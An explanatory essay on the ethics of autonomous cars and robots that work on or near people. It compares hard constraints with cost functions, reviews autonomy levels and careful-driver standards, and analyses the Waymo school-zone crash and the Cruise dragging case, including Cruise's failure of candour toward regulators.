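# Ethical constraints for autonomous cars, surgical robots and other machines in close contact with people

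## What changes when a machine acts on or near a person's body?

Driverless cars, surgical robots and care robots work in a person's path or on a person's body. The ethics of such machines is a young field between philosophy and engineering. It studies what a machine may do to people while doing its job, and how its makers can keep it within those limits. An ethical constraint is one such limit, which the machine must obey even when breaking it would help with the task.

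Three invented cases show the range of situations. A robotaxi passes a primary school at 40 km/h, or eleven metres per second, just as lessons end. Vans parked along the kerb hide the pavement from its sensors. In a hospital, a robot arm holds a blade a few millimetres above a patient's bowel while a surgeon watches on a screen. The tissue rises and falls with each breath, and an artery runs close by. In a flat, another arm is moving a spoonful of soup towards the mouth of a woman who cannot raise her own hands when she turns her head to answer her daughter.

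A welding arm in a factory raises few of these difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that typical industrial robots follow a fixed script with very little sensing. They can do this safely because a fence keeps people out. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 seminar of philosophers and computer scientists, names two traditional ways of protecting people from machines. One is to confine the machine to a strictly controlled place, as with factory arms and automated trains. The other is to give it very little power to change its surroundings, as with robot floor cleaners. Neither works for a surgical robot, which has to be where the patient is and be able to cut.

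A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose can also do serious harm, but somebody normally has to read the advice and act on it, which gives them a chance to doubt it. There is no such chance when a car approaches a child near a school, a robot operates on a patient, or a robotic arm feeds a woman soup. These machines can cause physical harm within a second, and often nobody can undo it. The person also can't easily move away, because the child has not seen the car, the patient is unconscious, and the woman cannot push the spoon aside.

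The three kinds of machine also differ from one another, and the differences bear on what each must not do.

| | Driverless car | Surgical robot | Robot that feeds, lifts or draws blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Passengers and everyone on or near the road | The patient | The person receiving care, sometimes a carer standing close |
| Did they consent? | Passengers did by getting in; pedestrians and cyclists never did | Yes, beforehand and to a particular operation (emergencies aside) | Usually, and they can withdraw midway; harder to tell where someone cannot speak or has dementia |
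| Who benefits | Passengers and the operator; pedestrians only if roads become safer overall | Chiefly the patient | Chiefly the person receiving care, also overstretched carers |
| Time for a decision | Often under a second | Moments when tissue shifts, minutes when choosing a plan | Usually seconds, less if the person coughs or slips |
| Is stopping safe? | Often, but not in a fast lane or on a railway crossing | Not always: an open vessel goes on bleeding | Usually with a spoon; not with a person in mid-air |
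| Whose standards apply | A careful driver's | A surgeon's | A nurse's or care worker's |

Consent is the sharpest difference between the surgical robot and the robotaxi. The patient has weighed the danger of the operation against the hoped-for cure, with a surgeon there to answer questions, and both the danger and the benefit fall to the patient. The child by the school has not agreed to any risk from the robotaxi. She gains from it only if such cars make streets safer in general, which is an empirical question, and that gain would not make up for her injury if one hit her. A surgical robot may therefore wound someone on purpose, which a car must never do, and the case for driverless cars cannot rest on their passengers' willingness to take risks.

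But consent has limits. A patient who agrees to a hernia repair has not agreed to the removal of anything else the software might flag. With everyday decisions such as meals, people need to be asked each time rather than sign a form once. A machine's competence to make a decision also doesn't settle who should make it. The philosopher James Moor remarks in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that a robot might be competent to decide what someone should have for her next meal, but that she would probably still be justified in wanting to decide for herself.

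Stopping a machine safely is also complicated. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard engineering vocabulary for automated driving, the state a car should reach after a failure depends on the vehicle's condition and location, and the system may weigh the relative risks of driving on, pulling off the road and stopping in place. Passing control between machine and human can also be dangerous at the wrong moment, so a highly automated car in a tight curve may delay giving control back to a passenger who asks for it.

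### Three ways to build ethics in

Suppose the robotaxi's makers want it to drive carefully near the school. They have roughly three options. The simplest is a hard constraint, a condition that the planner (the software that chooses the car's next movements) may never violate, whatever the benefit, such as "Never pass a blind gap beside a school faster than 15 km/h". The planner rules out every movement that would break this rule, then chooses the quickest of the rest.

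A cost function works differently. It scores each option with a formula and picks the lowest score, so that the planner can trade one harm against another, or against progress. Take a toy version in which the cost is the time in seconds plus a weight *w* times the chance of hitting someone:

cost = *T* + *w* × *p*

Suppose, using made-up figures, that holding speed past the vans takes 4 seconds with a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and slowing down takes 8 seconds with a chance of one in ten million. With *w* at ten million, the total cost is 4 + 10 = 14 for holding speed and 8 + 1 = 9 for slowing, so the car slows. With *w* at one million, the costs are 5 and 8.1, so the car holds its speed. The moral decision depends entirely on the weight, which someone at the company set. Even a large weight does not prohibit the riskier choice. At ten million, the car accepts the extra risk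 of holding speed if that saves more than nine seconds. If slowing took ten seconds longer instead of four, the car would drive past the children without slowing. Under the hard constraint, the length of the delay makes no difference.

Making every important consideration a hard constraint has drawbacks. Rules can conflict and leave a planner with no permitted option when it still has to act. A rule must also refer to things the sensors can detect, and "take care near children" does not. Fisher and colleagues observe that moral principles are often vague, depend on context and conflict with one another, and that nobody has completely formalised common-sense morality. But when constraints are written in symbols, engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that the software's reasoning follows them. They can also combine the two designs, using constraints to remove intolerable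 options and a cost function to rank the rest.

A third option is to aim for a good disposition. A good driver near a school slows down before she has calculated anything, because she notices the ball, the ice-cream van and the gap between the vans, and because she is careful by habit. Philosophers call a settled trait like this a virtue, and a professional virtue is one that a profession expects of its members, such as a surgeon's restraint. The closest equivalent in engineering is training a learned policy, a control program that learns from examples how to map sensor readings to the next movement. With enough examples of careful driving, it may learn to drive carefully in situations that no rule covers.

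Fisher and colleagues find training attractive because it needs no finished moral theory, only a rich enough set of cases with the right judgments on them. They also note that training is slow and error-prone, that people disagree about the right judgments, and that the resulting system may be unable to explain why its choice was moral. There is dispute over whether anything trained this way has a virtue or only behaves for the most part as if it did.

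(A warning about labels. Fisher and colleagues call the constraint-based approach "top-down" and the training approach "bottom-up". Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, use the same two labels the other way round, and Alan Winfield is an author of both papers. The plain names are safer.)

### Designed not to do wrong, or able to reason about it

Moor's related classification sorts machines into four categories by how ethics applies to them. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, such as a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground or a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant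 information, judge what to do in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

For machines close to people, the choice is between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A surgical robot whose software keeps the blade out of a marked zone around an artery is an implicit agent. One that weighed a singer's wish to keep her voice against the chance of leaving some tumour behind would be an explicit agent. Moor thinks that aiming only for implicit agents is "to be content with too little", though he grants them "a kind of built-in virtue", which comes from programming instead of from habit, as a person's would. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), an earlier version of the essay, adds that the difference may sometimes be only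 one of degree.

In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) try to sharpen this distinction. They say an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it, which designers typically ensure with a hard constraint that removes unethical actions from the options. They also class most cost functions as implicit, because they argue that a machine that receives a table of numbers and picks the action with the highest total is doing arithmetic like a calculator rather than moral reasoning.

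They also object to classifying machines by their internals, as Moor does, because complex systems are too opaque for a regulator to do this. Their own test for an explicit ethical agent relies on what can be established from outside the machine, and it has two conditions. First, observers have a theory of which actions count as ethical in the situation, and it predicts the machine's behaviour, at least in part, better than any known rival theory. Second, nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions. For example, suppose a robot floor cleaner is working near a toddler at the top of the stairs. If the maker can prove that the cleaner will never push the child, it is an implicit agent. If the maker can show only that it generally avoids such actions by predicting the consequences of its movements, it may be an explicit one.

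Under the second condition, a machine has explicit agency only where the guarantee no longer holds, and a patient in surgery might reasonably prefer the guarantee. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reply that nobody can have it in an open environment. They give the example of a car that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule. People would expect the car to break the rule, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think it will be hard or impossible to meet that expectation without some explicit agency.

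The example is weaker than it looks. A cost function that assigns a penalty of 5 to crossing a solid white line and ten million to a collision will make the car cross the line when it should, and by their own calculator argument this involves no explicit agency. But a cost function cannot detect that its penalties are wrong for the case at hand. If explicit reasoning is justified in machines that work near people's bodies, it will be for handling those cases.

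When Winfield and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. Critics had already complained that such robots are just "safety plus", ordinary safe behaviour extended slightly. Winfield and colleagues reply that a person who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole acts morally as well as safely, because of the intention behind the act, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. But a seat belt also embodies its designers' good intentions and would count as ethical by that measure, so the reply does little to answer the critics.

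Their remarks on perception are more useful. A machine can account only for the risks it detects, and those risks depend on who is there. The same movement endangers a frail old person more than a fit one, and the presence of a nurse changes the situation again. This applies to both implicit and explicit agents.

### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy is a grade for how much of a task the machine decides and carries out without a human. SAE International publishes the scale for driving. Its April 2021 edition is still current, although the equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is now marked "to be revised". Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed the scale for surgery in *Medical robotics* (2017) because medical robots had nothing comparable.

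| Level | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the car may warn or brake for a moment | The robot follows the surgeon's commands |
| 1 | The system handles steering or speed, the driver everything else | The surgeon has continuous control; the robot guides or restrains the movement |
| 2 | The system handles steering and speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The robot performs a task that the surgeon starts and monitors, such as a row of stitches |
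| 3 | The system does all the driving in set conditions; a human must take over on request | The robot proposes strategies; the surgeon selects or approves one |
| 4 | As level 3, but the system also copes by itself when something fails | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive | The robot performs the entire operation with no human |

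Autonomy levels for cars and surgical robots are not comparable, even when they have the same number. A level 4 car needs no one to watch it, and anyone inside is a passenger. Yang and colleagues compare a level 4 surgical robot to a trainee surgeon who operates while a senior surgeon supervises. They also point out that, even within medicine, level 3 can pose very different technical and regulatory problems for a home-assistive robot and a surgical one.

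SAE International stresses that a higher level does not mean a safer machine. The levels describe who is supposed to do what. The manufacturer assigns a level based on what the design is intended to do, because no set of tests could establish it conclusively. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a level 3 car still counts, under the standard, as the human ready to take over. A prototype designed for level 4 is still level 4 while a test driver sits ready to grab the wheel. Automatic emergency braking, which exists to prevent collisions, does not count towards a level because the levels cover only sustained driving.

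The levels also don't measure how hard the task is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, but driving a level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is a much harder task. A system's level therefore means little without its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

Reviewers can assign different autonomy levels to similar surgical robots. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some devices and procedures had already reached level 3. A few years later, *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, used the same scale but placed the commercial platforms at level 0, although its own chart listed robotic assistance for joint replacement and the robotic removal of prostate tissue as commercially solved problems. The ratings differ because the reviewers drew the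 boundaries in different places.

A robot's level of autonomy does indicate whose duties to ask about. At the lower surgical levels, the robot is a tool and the surgeon keeps all professional obligations. Yang and colleagues argue that at level 5, and possibly at level 4, the robot is also practising medicine, which the US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate because its remit covers devices. They suggest that the agency might certify the safety of the robot's design and let the medical profession license the robot, as it does human surgeons.

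## What does a driverless car owe the people around it?

The most famous ethical question about driverless cars concerns an unavoidable crash. A car's brakes fail as it nears a crossing, and it can either carry on and kill three pedestrians or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill its passenger. This is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 with a runaway tram whose driver must choose between a track with five people on it and a track with one. A human driver would act on reflex, but a car's makers would have to decide beforehand, which seemed to make answering the puzzle an engineering requirement.

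### Whom to hit

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues put the puzzle to the public in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors to their website chose between two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash, thirteen times in a session. Some scenarios set humans against pets, or a larger group against a smaller one. Others varied the victims' age, sex, fitness or social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. With enough combinations, the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

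"The Moral Machine experiment" collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people of high social status and spared criminals less often than dogs. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

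It is hard to know what a carmaker should do with these results. The visitors chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties and thirties with a college education. They also had to choose a victim. When Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), let people choose a car that treats everyone equally, most chose it for features such as age and sex. So the survey shows whom people favor when they have to discriminate, but it is weak evidence that they want cars to discriminate.

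In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's federal transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth forbids distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting one victim against another. General programming that reduces the number of injuries may still be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who did not help create them. The commission also thought engineers could not standardise responses to real dilemmas between one life and another in advance, because too much depends on the particular situation. In 2021 Germany wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into its road traffic law.

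Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), argues that the debate gives trolley dilemmas too much weight. They assume that the car has too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose its victim, and those assumptions are hard to reconcile. They also call for a personal moral verdict, whereas Himmelreich thinks a society whose members reasonably disagree about ethics faces the political problem of finding rules that everyone can be asked to live with. He would rather study situations such as a crossing with a poor view or a left turn across oncoming traffic, where an engineer must specify exactly how slowly the car approaches or how large a gap it accepts. A cautious or careless human driver affects only the few streets she drives along, but a fleet applies the same setting at every crossing it reaches.

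Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, three of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, concede in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care...* (2019) that the stark dilemma may hardly ever occur, but point out that milder versions of it occur all the time. When a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, keeping a little further from the lorry makes its passengers slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Nobody is choosing a victim, and no single crash would reveal a policy. But over a hundred million such passes, the distance the car is programmed to keep determines how many cyclists and how many passengers get hurt. The bull bar, a metal frame on the front of some off-road vehicles, had a similar effect because it protected the vehicle but increased the harm to any pedestrian it hit.

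Both sides now agree on what to study, since a car's position in its lane is the kind of ordinary driving decision Himmelreich wants to focus on. The dilemma is useful as a check on how a car distributes risk, and the German rule matters most there. A pedestrian who never agreed to the car's presence should not face extra danger for the comfort of the people inside it. But a car can distribute risk fairly and still impose far too much of it, for example by passing everyone at the same reckless speed.

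### The careful driver

Human drivers already owe other road users a legal duty of reasonable care, and a driver who hurts someone by falling short of it is negligent. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose treating the automated system as a "computer driver" that owes the same duty. After a harmful crash, a court would ask how an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have handled the situation. If she would have avoided or reduced the harm, the computer driver would be negligent and its maker liable. Otherwise, the maker would not be liable for the car's driving.

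Koopman and Widen's standard applies to each crash separately, which is the main way it differs from counting crashes. In an invented city, human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year, 80 adults and 20 children. A driverless fleet replaces them and injures only 50 a year, but 30 of those are children. Total injuries fall by half, while injuries to children rise by half. Under the standard, each injured child has a claim if a careful driver would have stopped in time, and the drop in adult injuries is no defence. Similarly, a human driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't use thirty years without an accident as a defence.

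The standard can also be more lenient than an average. If someone falls from a footbridge under the wheels, the crash counts in the statistics, but even a careful driver could not have prevented it, so the car has breached no duty.

Section 2 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, headed *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

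The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains the government's draft of these principles. It sets the standard at that of a careful and competent driver, and no higher. The department argues that this is still above average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and skilled drivers who don't always bother to drive well. The law commissions that advised on the legislation had considered two alternatives: a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, and a driver merely safer than average overall.

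"Careful and competent" has no agreed definition. When the Department for Transport asked for one, people mostly listed things such a driver does, so the draft consists of ten principles about behaviour. Self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", adapt to the road and the weather, and interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk. To address the worry about distribution, the sixth principle is that a vehicle should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The draft has no numerical target such as "20% fewer collisions", because early fleets will be too small to show statistically whether they have met one, and collision figures will be available only after the vehicles are on the road.

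Some respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence thought the human standard was too low for machines that never tire. Others worried that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could already be preventing injuries. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* (2026), object to the draft's wording on vulnerable road users. Under the draft, vehicles should be "considerate around" children, older adults and disabled people, which sounds to them weaker than the careful driving it is supposed to describe.

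A more serious difficulty is the department's inference from behaviour to safety. It believes that if vehicles behave carefully and competently, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. British officials have already adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. But an examiner who watches a learner for forty minutes can assume a great deal, including that the learner knows a person who disappears from view in front of the bonnet is still there. A car can pass the same test without any equivalent of that knowledge.

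The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026), which expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027. In October the trade association techUK wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) that the department would now analyse the responses. The association supports the proposed standard but wants guidance on how officials will apply it. The principles have no legal effect until both Houses of Parliament approve them.

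### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child in Santa Monica, California. The circumstances were close to the school example at the start of the previous section. Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV. The car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) at contact. She stood up straight away and walked to the pavement. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

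An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick braking spared the child a much more severe impact. Waymo's post does not name the model or give the reaction time it assumed. A likely candidate is the company's NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") model. According to slides by Trent Victor of Waymo, NIEON estimates how soon a sober driver whose eyes are always on the developing conflict would respond. That is a demanding comparison for reaction time, since few human drivers are watching the right spot at the right moment.

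The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives much more detail about the setting in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child was nine years old. At about 8:30 in the morning, the car, by then empty, had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left into the next street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The crash happened in a school zone with a limit of 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a stretch where the limit was 15.

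Both accounts give the 17 mph figure and the same order of events. The NTSB confirms that the car braked but gives no speed at impact, so the figure of under 6 mph comes only from Waymo so far. Waymo's post leaves out the school, the time of day and the speed limits, so a reader would picture a pedestrian running out on an ordinary street.

That omission matters because Waymo's comparison apparently treats the speed as part of the "same situation". The model driver is already doing 17 mph when the child appears, so the comparison covers only how fast each driver reacts. But a careful driver might have chosen to go more slowly beside a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

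By rough arithmetic, approaching 2 mph slower could have achieved as much as the machine's faster reactions. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by an equal amount over each metre. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph took 17² − 6² = 253 off the square of the speed. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so a car braking equally hard from the same spot would have stopped before reaching the girl. The human driver in Waymo's model slowed only to 14 mph, taking off 17² − 14² = 93, because she braked later, by roughly a quarter to a third of a second on a dry road. That driver would also have stopped in time from 12 mph if she needed at least half a second to respond. These sums assume steady, equally hard braking and a child who appears at the same distance ahead of the car. Real braking is less regular, and a slower car would have met the child at a different moment.

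In the car's defence, it was going 8 mph below the limit where it hit her, and plenty of human drivers would have been going faster. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* suggests that it was probably speeding moments earlier, inside the 15-mph stretch, but the published facts don't establish that. A car that left the stretch at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 within a few metres by accelerating gently. The NTSB also hasn't reported whether the car was holding 17 mph or still accelerating out of its turn. If it was on its way to 25 mph, it was going at a moderate speed more because it had just turned a corner than because it was being cautious around children.

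Reaction time is the right comparison for judging how well the car handled the emergency, and on Waymo's figures it did very well. But that comparison can't show whether the car was careful, because much of a careful driver's skill lies in preventing emergencies. To test whether it was careful, an investigator would have to find out how fast careful drivers pass that queue at half past eight in the morning, and give the modelled human driver that speed instead of the car's. The average speed on the street would not do, since many drivers go past schools too fast. Under the UK draft, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances, and drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules.

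American regulators have also framed the case in terms of caution. On 28 January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). NHTSA also reports that other children and a crossing guard were in the area. Investigators will examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact.

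Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, lists every aspect of the crash as under investigation, with the probable cause still to be determined. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the NHTSA inquiry without reporting any outcome. (The news that day was a separate query about Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.)

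Like Waymo, Tesla faces questions about speed near schools. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three video links, and NHTSA has yet to decide whether to open a full investigation. The filing lists no crashes or injuries, so counting crashes would not reveal a problem. But if the allegation is true, the cars are already failing the careful-driver standard.

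### A woman under the car

The other test case occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human-driven Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the engineers' term for a safe stop after a failure, and on many roads the kerb is a better place to stop than the middle of a lane. According to Fortune (2024), the software had classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. In an analysis commissioned by the company, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the system had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the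 car had hit her, and been wrong about the car's own position (Carrier Management, 2024). Exponent concluded that without those errors the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

Koopman, who studied the published investigations, thinks the failures started earlier. He argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting the woman. Its software could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be struck. It lost track of her once the Nissan had hit her, and when the pull-over began it no longer took into account that the car had just run over someone. One of the car's cameras had her legs partly in view while the car dragged her.

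A careful driver who sees a person hit in the next lane brakes at once, whoever is to blame, because she cannot predict where that person will land. A driver who has felt her car go over somebody gets out and looks rather than moving the car to a better parking place. These responses are obvious to people, which is perhaps why lists of good driving behaviour tend to leave them out. None of the ten British draft principles expressly covers what a vehicle should do after it has hit someone, although the first would apply whatever rules the Highway Code sets for drivers after a collision.

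A driverless car owes the people around it care after a collision as well as before it. At a minimum, a car that has hit a person, or may have, should stay still until somebody has confirmed that moving it will not make things worse. Koopman recommends waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian, and believes that this alone would have prevented the dragging. His longer analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), notes that Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. Remote confirmation could have worked that night because people who could see what was happening were already connected to the car, but the car was not required to wait for them.

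The rule can't be absolute. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing, or is on fire, may have to move with someone lying close by, and a remote assistant may lose the connection. These cases justify sending a person to the scene quickly and defining the exceptions narrowly, but not a system that moves off by default when it has misread the crash.

In Santa Monica, Waymo's car did things in the right order. According to the NTSB, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl was on her feet by then, so this was a much easier case than San Francisco, and NHTSA has not finished examining it. Even so, a human looked before the car pulled over in Santa Monica, whereas the San Francisco car pulled over without that check.

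### Telling the regulator

Cruise also failed in its duty of candour on the day after the crash. This is the duty to tell those affected, and the regulator, fully and promptly what went wrong. Doctors owe a duty of candour to patients they have harmed. Candour matters especially with driverless cars because there is no driver to question and the company holds the video and sensor records. Pedestrians depend on regulators to decide whether a robotaxi should be on the road, and regulators depend on what the company tells them.

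The fullest account of Cruise's conduct is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, including some who were about to brief officials. That day Cruise representatives met NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the San Francisco mayor's office. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything, let it "speak for itself", and assumed officials would ask about anything that needed explaining. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video fully and clearly. Nobody from Cruise told them in words that the car had moved off again with the woman underneath.

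Some early media reports had blamed Cruise's car for the initial collision, and Quinn Emanuel found the leadership "fixated" on correcting them. Cruise therefore told officials and journalists, correctly, that the Nissan had caused the accident, but did not tell them that its own car had dragged the woman. The video that Cruise showed to journalists stopped just before its car reached her.

The written reports are harder to excuse, since no bad connection could affect them. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise sent NHTSA a report that had to describe what happened after the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that description left out the dragging, and a further report ten days after the accident did not correct it. Cruise did give NHTSA the full video the same day. The company's defenders take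 this as a sign of good faith, and it does count against a planned cover-up. But a regulator should not have to find the worst fact about a crash by searching a video that came with a misleading summary.

How much of this was deliberate remains in dispute. In its summary of the Quinn Emanuel findings, Cruise emphasises that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators in the spoken briefings of 3 October. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the officials who complained. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under a three-year deferred prosecution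 agreement, it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and to report to prosecutors each year on a new safety compliance programme. The charge concerned the written record, so it does not strictly contradict the lawyers' finding about the meetings, but it does make their milder reading of events less persuasive.

California's DMV had suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Neither a careful-driver test nor a count of collisions would have detected Cruise's silence, because both assess the car's conduct rather than the company's. That silence still affected the safety of everyone else on the street. Until officials knew that a Cruise car could drive off with a person underneath it, they had no reason to ask whether the rest of the fleet would do the same.

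Waymo did better in January 2026. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that the company notified NHTSA on the day of the crash and told the public the following Wednesday. But candour also means including unfavourable facts. Waymo's post said that a modelled driver would have hit the child at 14 mph and did not mention the nearby elementary school, which parents on that street would have wanted to know about first.

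## How can a duty of care be written into a car's motion planner?

A court can decide after a crash what a careful driver would have done, but a car's programmers have to define careful driving beforehand, in numbers, for streets they have never seen. Most of that definition goes into the motion planner.

A typical planner takes the positions and speeds of everything the sensors have detected and predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. It then generates many candidate paths, such as holding the lane at the current speed, braking gently or drifting half a metre to the left. It discards the paths that break a hard constraint, scores the rest with a cost function and starts to follow the path with the lowest score. It repeats this a fraction of a second later with new sensor data, so the car rarely follows any path to its end.

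Programmers can write a duty of care into the planner's constraints, its cost function or its predictions. The predictions matter because if they leave out the possibility that someone will step out from behind a van, the planner won't slow the car to allow for it.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, match cost functions and hard constraints to two schools of moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and a cost function similarly adds up the expected bad results of each path. Deontologists hold that some duties bind us whatever the results, and a hard constraint works the same way. Gerdes and Thornton, both engineers, argue that if philosophers can state a principle as a cost or a rule, control engineers already know how to program it.

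Their basic cost function makes a car follow a line smoothly:

cost = *C*₁ × (sum of squared distances from the line) + *C*₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

The planner adds up both terms over a series of moments in the near future. A larger *C*₂ reduces steering corrections, which makes the ride gentler but lets the car stray further from the line. That choice is not a moral one, but if an engineer adds a third term for the danger to a pedestrian, its weight determines how much passenger discomfort is acceptable to keep the pedestrian safer.

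For that reason Gerdes and Thornton want to keep collisions out of the trade-off. An engineer could give hitting a pedestrian a million times the weight of a jerk of the wheel, but weights that far apart can cause numerical problems and produce abrupt, extreme commands. They also make it harder to see which goal comes first. A constraint is clearer because it requires the car to take a path that avoids the collision if one exists, however rough the steering.

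Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed where it was. Such a car would wait behind a parked van until the van moved, blocking the traffic behind it. When they softened the boundaries, so that the planner could cross one at a penalty, the car went around the obstacle. The penalty can be low where overtaking is legal and high where the car cannot see far enough ahead. The constraint against hitting other vehicles still applies.

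A planner that gives every rule a finite penalty has the opposite fault, because it will sometimes break a rule to avoid a larger penalty. Suppose it counts one point for each second of delay and 30 points for crossing a solid line. It will cross whenever it expects to wait more than 30 seconds otherwise, even just before a blind bend, unless its designers set a higher penalty for crossing there.

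Gerdes and Thornton observe that human drivers treat traffic law in much the same way, rolling through stop signs and driving slightly above the limit. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Google also programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggest treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic rules as costs.

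That division is too simple for a street outside a school. The constraint against collisions covers only people the car has detected. It doesn't protect a child behind a van until she appears, and by then the car's speed largely determines whether it can avoid hitting her. The speed limit is one of the few rules that protect her before she is detected, so it should rank above lane markings.

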